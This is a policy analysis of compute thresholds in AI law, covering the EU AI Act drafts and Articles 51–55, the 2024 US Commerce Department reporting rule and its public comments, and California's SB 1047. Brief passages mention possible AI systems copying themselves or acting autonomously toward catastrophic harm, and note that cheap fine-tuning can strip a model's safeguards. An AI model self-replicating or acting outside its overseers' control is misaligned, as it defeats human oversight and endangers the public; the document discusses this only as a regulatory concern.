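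External evaluation adds about €101,000. The calculation includes ten days of outside experts' time at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and a month of support from the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's staff. It also assumes a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. For a model of 10^26, the evaluation takes three months and the chance of a repeat is 90%, which brings the cost to about €410,000. Documentation and a quality management system add €360,000 for models of every size, a figure adapted from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

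The Future Society based its investment figures on GPT-4, whose training compute it put at 2.15 × 10^25 operations. It assumed that OpenAI had bought 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million in total. As a check, it took 70% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on computing and data in 2022, which gave about €259 million. Adding €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year of staff and €2 million for energy to the chip cost brought the total to about €457 million. It then scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute and kept the staff cost fixed.

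Most of the assumptions about compliance costs are deliberately high, but the investment figures are also high, which lowers the percentage. At 10^24, staff account for about two-thirds of the investment because The Future Society assigned every developer half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. If a smaller company spent a quarter as much on staff, compliance would cost about 2.8% of its investment instead of 1.34%.

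The treatment of the chips matters more. The Future Society charged their full purchase price to a single model, without allowing for later use. It argued that leading developers buy their own chips and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for such runs. But at the rental prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000, so compliance would have cost more than the computing. Those prices were optimistic and for newer chips, and a compliance cost of €0.8 million would hardly have stopped a company with Aleph Alpha's backing. Still, the figure of roughly 1% assumes a company buys a whole cluster for one model, and the share would be much higher for a start-up that rents.

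The estimate also leaves out delays to product launches, which the European AI Forum had complained about. The Future Society called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope" and noted that no technical standards for Article 28b existed yet. It still recommended "with great confidence" binding rules from 10^24 upwards that were stricter than those under discussion. The calculations support a narrower conclusion, that evaluation and paperwork would be a minor expense for the companies at or near 10^25.

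### From 10^26 to 10^25

On 28 November the presidency sent the member states a full draft, again titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). Eight days later the negotiators had a new version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The table compares both drafts with the October plan.

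| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Level of the best models expected in 2024–25 | 10^26 | 10^25, cumulative |
| User numbers | Separate category for widely used systems | 10,000 business users also enough for the stricter tier | No automatic effect |
| Deadline for notice | None given | Two weeks after crossing | Two weeks after crossing or learning that the model will cross |
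| Means of changing the number | Implementing act | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Main extra duties | Outside red-teaming, risk assessment, independent audits | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity, help with codes of practice | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity, energy reporting |

The lower threshold brought existing models into the stricter tier. The Future Society counted GPT-4 and, less certainly, one from Inflection. The duties for providers of other models became lighter. The November draft required all providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them by standard methods, but the December draft required this only for models with systemic risk.

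Neither draft gives a reason for the new number. The change to delegated acts is easier to explain. The presidency preferred implementing acts, which give the member states more influence, but it had told the governments in November that it would probably have to give way to the Parliament on some of them.

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. They agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on models, since binding duties stayed in the law. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted remained as a way for providers to show compliance. The Parliament also conceded a lot, because most of the Article 28b requirements for all foundation models now applied only above the threshold or not at all.

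Hacker published his statement two days later. He welcomed the deal but thought 10^25 was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to use its new power to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would add models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He would also have prohibited the open release of "quite highly-performing" models from about 10^23, because users who can download a model can easily remove its safeguards.

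He argued for 10^24 on the grounds that models of this size already showed systemic risks and that companies could afford the rules. He mentioned experiments in which foundation models produced illegal content, but he offered no evidence that the risks begin at about 10^24 rather than above or below it. His claim that companies could afford the rules relied on The Future Society's estimate of about 1%, so his support for 10^24 does not independently confirm The Future Society's position, at least on cost. Unlike Google, both accepted compute as the trigger, and they disagreed with the negotiators only about the level.

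### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The adopted articles follow the December draft closely, with several changes.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Evaluators are expected to judge this with technical tools, including benchmarks. Crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. Google's preferred criterion thus became the formal one, with compute as provisional evidence for it. Because the definition becomes harder to meet as the best models improve while the compute threshold stays fixed, a provider whose model is well above 10^25 but far behind its competitors has an obvious argument for an exemption.

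Article 52 requires providers to give notice within two weeks and lets them rebut the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, data, benchmark results and reach. The annex keeps the test of 10,000 business users as a sign of wide reach. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a new assessment if it has new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the stricter class.

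Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models above and below the threshold. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Openly released models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements unless they present systemic risk.

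Article 55 also requires providers of models in the stricter class to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, mitigate risks, report incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware. Energy reporting, which the December draft had placed among these duties, became part of the documentation for all models.

The AI Act omits the compulsory outside testing and auditing in the October plan. *The EU AI Act*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticised this as a loophole because companies test their own models and report the results. The AI Office can demand access and run its own evaluation, but the centre doubted that it could hire enough experts. The centre defended the threshold as imperfect but "the best currently available".

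The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can add benchmarks and other indicators to the test in the same way. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change, but it does not specify whether they should raise or lower the threshold. Companies and safety groups later pressed the Commission in opposite directions.

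## The 2024 federal reporting rule and the comments on it

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed two rules to implement President Biden's executive order. The first, in January, would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The second, in September, would have required American developers to report on their own models. Safety groups supported the September draft and asked BIS to collect more information, while trade associations accepted its purpose but wanted less frequent reports. BIS never finalized the September rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

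### Reports from cloud companies

The January proposal would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell BIS when such a customer trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised BIS to go ahead with the identity checks but delay the reports on models until allied countries agreed to similar rules. BIS has authority only over American cloud companies, and the draft did not even cover their foreign subsidiaries. A foreign developer who wanted to avoid being reported to the US government could rent computing elsewhere, in which case the American company would lose the business and BIS would learn nothing about the model.

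Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought the definition was too broad. They reasoned that any model that can write computer code might help a hacker, and most new language models could write code. The rule's scope would therefore depend mostly on the word "large", which BIS had not yet defined. They recommended a compute threshold, which they called imperfect but "likely the best option". CSET had reached the same view about models trained through cloud providers in an earlier docket on chip export controls. The two analysts did not suggest a number. They wrote that a low threshold would flag more models than BIS could review, and a high one would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities.

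If a reporting threshold relies on cloud companies, a customer can split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report. A developer knows the total for its own run, which is one reason to require developers to report, as the September draft did.

Feldgoise and Dohmen's most basic doubt was whether BIS should monitor training at all. A foreign hacker can download an existing model for free instead of training one, and criminals had already used Meta's openly released Llama 2. They asked BIS to explain why it wanted to monitor training rather than use, and suggested that looking for harmful uses on cloud platforms might work better, if that was technically possible. No compute threshold would resolve this objection. The objection matters less for the September draft, whose stated purpose was to find out what American companies were building.

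In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute also commented in the export-control docket. *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) briefly discusses thresholds for foundation models but mainly argues for building monitoring features into chips.

### The first survey

BIS met the order's 90-day deadline for requiring the first reports from developers. According to its September notice in the Federal Register, it issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The federal government therefore collected some reports under the order. BIS's press release for the September draft, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a pilot. Neither document names the companies, counts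 them or describes their answers.

The best public clue to BIS's survey questions is a comment on the September draft from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA asked BIS to revise parts of the survey. Judging by those requests, BIS had asked for scores on general benchmarks and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and had raised the role of outside evaluators and the possibility of a pause in development or release. SIIA objected to some of this, writing that outside evaluators can inform a decision to release a model but are not usually in a position to say whether the model is fit for release. It also preferred that BIS ask whether a company had the right safeguards rather than ask about a pause.

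### What the September draft required

The draft of 11 September 2024 would have made the survey an ongoing reporting requirement. It applied to American citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies. BIS estimated that the compute thresholds would limit the rule to between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

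A person or company had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, whatever kind of model it produced. The notice repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers a model's capabilities and number of parameters, but that definition affected only the questions BIS would ask after being notified. BIS believed that the threshold exceeded the training compute of all or nearly all models in use, so at first companies would have qualified mostly through planned runs or their hardware. Models trained mainly on biological data, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, were to have a separate survey.

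For hardware, BIS kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed a cluster had to exceed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. The draft also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so linked sites could apparently count as one cluster.

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. A developer planning a training run for September 2025 would have listed it in April and again in July. A company would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, then 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that had given notice and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

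BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, so it had to explain why the government needed this information for the national defence. It said that military suppliers would need access to the best models, and that those models had to work reliably where an error could kill someone and had to withstand cyberattacks. It also said that the government had to prepare for adversaries who used similar models. This last reason let BIS ask for results of the tests for dangerous capabilities that the order had listed.

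The legal basis influenced the comments on both sides. The Future of Life Institute tied nearly every request to "the national defense", and SIIA asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to it.

### What the safety groups asked BIS to collect

Several of the main comments are dated 11 October, the deadline, so the two sides mostly wrote without seeing each other's arguments. BIS would have answered those arguments in a final rule, but its draft and the comments themselves contain some replies.

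The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was the most satisfied with the draft. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backs the quarterly schedule and suggests a clearer description of the information companies must supply. The group also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. It argued that even with reporting, a company might rush to release a model without enough testing unless the law required safety measures or clarified who would be liable for harm.

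The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). It argued that a list of a company's recent and planned activities is of limited use without information on how well the company protects its models. It therefore wanted the first report to cover everything the company had done so far, along with its safety and security measures, and later reports to update that account.

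Chaudhry also wanted fuller results from red-team tests. Developers usually report averages, but the rare worst result matters more when a single biological attack could be catastrophic. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data, or at least the range and distribution of the results, including outliers that testers had set aside. Developers would also send anonymised profiles of the testers, giving their field, experience and any financial ties to the developer, because a reassuring result means little if nobody on the team knew the subject. These requests are sensible, but raw data from a successful test could include dangerous instructions the testers had extracted. BIS would then have had to protect those instructions from theft, and the trade associations already doubted its security plans.

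Four groups worried about what might happen between the quarterly notices. The largest clusters could complete 10^26 operations in about a month, so a developer could decide on a run after one notice and finish it before the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risks of AI surpassing human intelligence, wanted companies to report such unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. It noted that companies on a fixed calendar might otherwise be tempted to start risky runs just after filing a report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS request extra reports to capture sudden breakthroughs.

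Chaudhry and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, focused more on what a model turned out to be able to do than on unplanned runs. Palisade proposed that companies report major improvements with imminent implications for national defence within five days. Chaudhry proposed a week for "unforeseen" behaviour, meaning dangerous capabilities that one would not reasonably expect from the company's planned activities. Because that test depends on what the company expected, a company with vague expectations would rarely have to report anything under it.

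Palisade also recommended that companies estimate when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. BIS could then have compared later results with these forecasts. MIRI asked for forecasts too, and for details of how companies were using AI to speed up their own research.

The draft relied on companies to describe their own conduct, and three groups wanted BIS to also hear from other people. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees, who might know that a report was misleading or disagree with its interpretation of the evidence. IAPS suggested a voluntary channel that would also be open to third parties. Under Palisade's plan, the most detailed of the three, employees would write to the same email address as their employers, and companies would confirm in each report that their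 non-disclosure agreements did not prevent this. BIS would also interview employees from several teams every quarter. Palisade wanted legal protection from retaliation but thought an anonymous channel would be worth having even without it.

These channels would have given BIS some way to check what companies told it, which the draft otherwise lacked. Apart from the interviews, they would have taken little of the companies' time. The comments from the three trade associations don't discuss them.

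As another check, Chaudhry proposed a register of large clusters, down to the individual chips. Chip-makers would report large sales, buyers would report large resales, and chips might eventually verify their own location. The argument was partly that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing. But the register would have used the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so it would have missed smaller clusters, just as the training threshold missed smaller runs.

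MIRI suggested about a dozen questions on clusters alone, including how much power each one used, what share of its time went to training, and which customers bought amounts of computing just below the threshold, since they might be avoiding it. It also suggested asking how an operator would shut a cluster down, and cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. MIRI openly wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous AI development. That aim goes well beyond surveying defence suppliers, and BIS would have had trouble justifying some of the questions under the law it was using.

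IAPS wanted BIS to pass safety-critical information from the reports to other bodies, perhaps as a clearing house that sorted reports and sent them on. It also wanted BIS to develop reporting standards with a range of outside groups. Palisade wanted each company to fill in a short summary form that officials without technical training could understand.

### Safety groups on the threshold

Most of these requests concern the contents and timing of the reports. Only the Center for AI Policy and MIRI addressed the threshold itself, and both accepted compute as the measure. The Center for AI Policy supported it as an "interim and evolving" threshold. MIRI called it an imperfect measure that BIS should keep until a better one existed.

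| Group | Reports between quarterly notices | Channel for employees | Training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | – | – | Keep compute for now and update it |
| Future of Life Institute (Chaudhry) | Within a week, for unforeseen behaviour | Confidential | – |
| IAPS | On request, for sudden breakthroughs | Voluntary, also open to third parties | – |
| Palisade Research | Within five days, for major capability gains | Protected or anonymous, plus interviews | – |
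| MIRI | Within about a week, for unplanned runs | – | Keep compute and update it, probably downwards |

*A dash means that the point is not among the group's listed recommendations.*

MIRI expected the threshold to need lowering. It cited an estimate that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in October 2026, an eighth of the reporting threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26 in October 2024. MIRI also pointed to OpenAI's recent o1 model, which improves its answers by using more inference compute. Such techniques can make a model more capable without adding to the count of training operations. MIRI thought BIS might one day have to stop relying on operation counts, and that the reports would help BIS decide when to do so.

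Mozilla (2024), the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, also wanted regular updates, with a review at least every six months, but for the opposite reason. It feared that a fixed threshold would come to cover many ordinary developers as the industry grew. BIS seems to have shared this view, since it wrote that updates might limit the number of additional companies the rule affected. Everyone who discussed updates agreed that 10^26 would become outdated, but MIRI expected it to need lowering, while Mozilla and BIS were thinking of raising it. The draft promised only that the threshold would be updated "as appropriate", which could satisfy both sides until BIS had to choose between raising and lowering it.

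### Trade associations on burden and clarity

The three main trade associations did not ask BIS to drop the rule or to stop using compute thresholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted reports once a year. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted them once or twice a year, and CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

All three disputed BIS's estimate that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, so its estimate comes to at least 333 hours a year for each company, or about 83 hours a quarter. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. The Chamber mistakenly called 333 hours a maximum. The associations said the true burden would be far greater, since a report would need engineers, red-team testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand for computing, but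 none of them gave its own figure.

The Center for AI Policy replied, in effect, that the cost was minimal next to that of developing large models or running clusters. Even if each company spent ten times BIS's estimate, or about 3,300 hours a year, at $200 an hour, the total would be about $670,000, roughly 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a single run of 10^26 operations. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but few start-ups could pay for such a run or own such a cluster. The demand on specialists' time may be a better objection than the money, since the few people who could answer BIS's questions about dangerous capabilities would often be the ones testing for them.

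There was more room for agreement on reporting frequency than the opening positions suggest. MIRI thought quarterly notices were about right and said that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. Two notices a year, each covering the next six months, would have covered every planned run. CCIA and SIIA could have accepted that schedule, and prompt reports of unplanned runs would have covered most of what the notices missed. The annual notices the Chamber wanted would have left half of each year uncovered unless BIS had also lengthened the planning period.

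Some of the requests for clarity exposed faults in the drafting. All three associations asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. According to the introduction to the Federal Register notice, a company with no changes could send a simple notification saying so. But the text of the regulation allowed such a notification only for companies with no relevant activities. It also required notice of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which does not obviously include continuing to run one. CCIA proposed that companies simply confirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation, and BIS seems to have intended something similar.

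Mozilla asked when a project counted as planned. A start-up might have an early idea for a large model but no money to build it, and the draft did not specify whether that was a plan. The draft defined "knowledge", but the word does not appear elsewhere in the regulation.

Both sides largely agreed about secrecy. The draft would have treated answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the president finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The associations wanted BIS to confirm that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, would not apply, and to explain how it would protect the data. The draft required email for notices but left open how companies would submit their detailed answers. CCIA and SIIA objected to email, and the Center for AI Policy shared the concern and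 suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. New training methods and the location of model weights would get the strictest protection, officials could share test results with the government's AI Safety Institute, and harmless information could circulate more freely. But MIRI warned BIS against collecting too little information just because it was sensitive. CCIA and SIIA saw the sensitivity as a reason to collect less and asked for "data minimization", meaning that BIS should collect only what it needed.

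### How to count the operations

SIIA and CCIA also asked for a common way to measure training compute. If two developers counted differently, one might report a run that the other would leave out. Both recommended the principles that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published after BIS issued its first survey.

Besides its note on multiplications and additions, the draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. But it applied the threshold to a "training run" without saying whether successive stages counted as one run or several. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would require a notice if the stages counted as one run, but neither stage would reach the threshold on its own. The EU had avoided this problem by making its count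 cumulative. CCIA wanted BIS to list the activities that did not count as training. Such a list would have made the rule clearer but could also have given developers ways to stay below the threshold.

Letting the companies that had to report write the method for counting compute carried an obvious risk. But a standard that BIS had checked would have been better than each company choosing its own, and safety groups had as much reason as the industry to want one.

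### Performance in place of compute

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported collecting information about the industry. But its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* called compute "a poor measure of AI model risk", citing Sara Hooker's critique. The center argued that a large model might be harmless while a smaller one with better performance might be dangerous. It wanted thresholds that were based on performance and changed as capabilities and risks did.

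It pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department already took this approach. The AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines from July 2024 recommended assessing the risk of misuse from a model's capabilities. But those guidelines were meant to help developers judge their models, while BIS was deciding which companies to question. BIS's draft would also have asked companies about capabilities, after BIS had used compute to identify them.

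A performance threshold would also have conflicted with the draft's timetable, because BIS wanted reports of training runs up to six months before they began. The Center for Data Innovation did not propose a test or a score, and it conceded that the relationship between a model's capabilities and its potential for harm can be unclear.

The Center for Data Innovation's point about smaller models was harder to answer, and MIRI made much the same one. The safety groups' proposals for urgent reports would not have solved the problem, because they applied to companies already subject to the rule. A developer with a highly capable model could have stayed below both the training and the cluster thresholds without reporting anything to BIS. A performance test used alongside the compute threshold could have caught such models after training, but the Center wanted to shift away from compute altogether.

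### Open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation and Mozilla both argued that BIS had written the rule with companies in mind. In an open-source project, volunteers in several countries may work on a model that nobody clearly owns. Mozilla described an American programmer who contributes to such a project in their free time and later finds that the model has crossed the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project or what work is planned next. The Center for Data Innovation feared that the paperwork would discourage people from contributing.

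The draft covered individuals, so Mozilla was right to ask for guidance. But it applied to whoever was "conducting" the training run, and someone who contributes code is not obviously conducting one. A run of 10^26 operations also needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, so volunteers could hardly do one without a backer, and whoever paid for the computing or operated the machines should be easy to identify.

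The objection is stronger against BIS's questions about who held a model's weights and how they protected them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy and there is no secret left to protect. BIS could still have asked different, useful questions about an open model, such as what tests its developer had run before releasing it.

Along with less regulation, Mozilla wanted BIS to ask about training data and about tests for bias and security faults, and to make the answers available where possible to inform later policy. It also wanted BIS to share what it learned about security vulnerabilities with other AI companies and open-source projects, and IAPS made a similar request. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts open models, also filed a comment. The leading AI developers seem to have left the public argument to their trade associations, and no venture capital firm appears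 to have published its own comment.

### The end of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS never issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The January 2024 survey is the only reporting exercise for developers that BIS is known to have carried out under the order.

It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. In April 2026, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed. But the entry relies on a November 2024 copy of the document, so it might not show a later withdrawal.

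The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left intact BIS's power to do so, which came from the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act. A later administration could use that power again. Only a statute would have survived a change of president, so the Center for AI Policy's request to Congress mattered more than most of the proposed changes to the draft. Congress would have had to pass that statute within a few months.

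The 10^26 threshold had meanwhile entered another federal rule. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published new export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the weights of AI models. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the rule used compute as a proxy for capability, as the 2023 order had. The controls on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

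Companies were to start complying with parts of that rule on 15 May. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS officials were told not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

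## California's SB 1047 and the veto of September 2024

While the US Commerce Department was preparing its reporting rule, California's legislature considered a bill that imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill on 29 September.

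### Which models the bill covered

The final definition, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), described a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2026, the dollar threshold would have risen with inflation.

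Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. The bill treated most other copies as "derivatives", which the original developer would have had to consider in its safety planning.

The bill's final text seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, $10 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so copies fine-tuned with less than that would not count. A copy altered for a few thousand dollars could have been neither a derivative nor a covered model, although cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

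From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update both compute thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. This mattered because the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute test. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If the price of computing kept halving every two years, $100 million would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 operations by 2028.

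The agency could therefore have narrowed the law by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it to 10^25 would have had no effect, because a run of that size cost far less than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the legislature might have to change the cost test itself if models costing less than $100 million turned out to be dangerous.

### How the definition changed

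The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) examined in April had no cost test and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark criterion was meant to keep the law useful as developers learned to do more with less compute. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

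| Change to the definition | When | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| No more performance test | By June | Followed criticism from the Senate committee and industry |
| New $100 million cost test | By June | Wiener, to spare start-ups |
| Fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25, in place of 25% of the original compute | June | Assembly committee amendments |
| Yearly updates to the compute thresholds from 2027 | June | Assembly committee amendments |
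| New $10 million cost test for fine-tuning | August | Anthropic had asked for a similar test |
| An existing agency to make the updates, in place of a new Frontier Model Division | August | Anthropic had asked for the division's removal |

The Assembly committee doubted its own fine-tuning threshold, which would have made the original developer responsible even for copies that others had fine-tuned with nearly a third as much compute as the original training. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. Using OpenAI's guidance, it estimated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

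The Assembly committee also removed the "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most duties by showing that its model would not have dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this a catch-22, because developers had to make the judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The Senate committee had replied that developers only had to decide whether they could rule out such capabilities, and that those who could not were still allowed to train the model with safeguards. The Assembly committee thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models from a bill that treated large models as inherently risky.

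Without the exemption, the bill gave developers no equivalent of EU providers' right to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model proved harmless could have released it but would still have been subject to yearly audits and statements.

### Reports, shutdowns and liability

The reporting duties resembled parts of the federal draft, although the reports went to California's Attorney General and some had to be public. Before training, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol that described its tests and safeguards, with sensitive details removed. Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year afterward, a senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. The statement had to assess what serious harm the model could cause and how far the protocol might fail to prevent it.

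Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of important controls, or a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm mainly as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes committed by a largely autonomous model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit.

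Much of the opposition concerned duties beyond reporting. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. Filing a report late could lead to a court order but not this penalty.

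### The sponsors' case

Wiener defended the choice of compute in a statement that the Senate committee quoted. He wrote that the largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations, and that tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Because average performance rises predictably with compute, he argued, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing them. The threshold therefore covered models larger than those for which safety evidence existed.

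In July, Wiener (2024) told two of the bill's critics, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the 10^26 threshold was a clear way to exclude models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* had also suggested using the number as an exemption. Wiener's argument is a good reason not to burden existing models, but a weaker reason to exempt later, more efficient models below the threshold.

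The sponsors emphasised different benefits. In its April letter, the Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems could not copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. Encode Justice stressed that the bill would cover only models costing at least $100 million, and that none yet publicly existed.

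Economic Security California Action was more concerned with competition. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the cloud computing and large models that smaller companies needed, and it supported a section of the bill that required transparent prices and banned price discrimination. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the section as unrelated to catastrophic risk. The section does not appear in the August text, but a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, remained.

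Both committees relied heavily on the argument that leading companies had already promised similar testing. Those promises suggested that the companies could afford to comply with the bill, but not that the tests worked. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wanted independent audits because companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Assembly committee later made audits compulsory.

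### Objections to the threshold

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, predicted in April that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the definition equated size with risk, so the bill would burden responsible developers of large models while missing dangerous small ones. The Assembly committee addressed the first complaint by providing for yearly updates, but the second remained. The Chamber wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology, and was not asking for a lower threshold.

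Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In his reply, Wiener described one of the letter's objections as a concern that a threshold of 10^26 might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. He called the concern understandable and pointed to the new power to update the threshold.

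Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed attack on the threshold, which it called "arbitrary and shifting". It argued that the $100 million cutoff would not protect start-ups because many had raised more than that from investors. But the cutoff applied to the computing cost of training one model, not to money raised, and a start-up that spent that much could probably pay for the required tests.

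The firm also warned that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had already passed the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. It misread the threshold, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was itself covered, and no such model was publicly known. The firm was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, since the developer's duties applied only to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the threshold.

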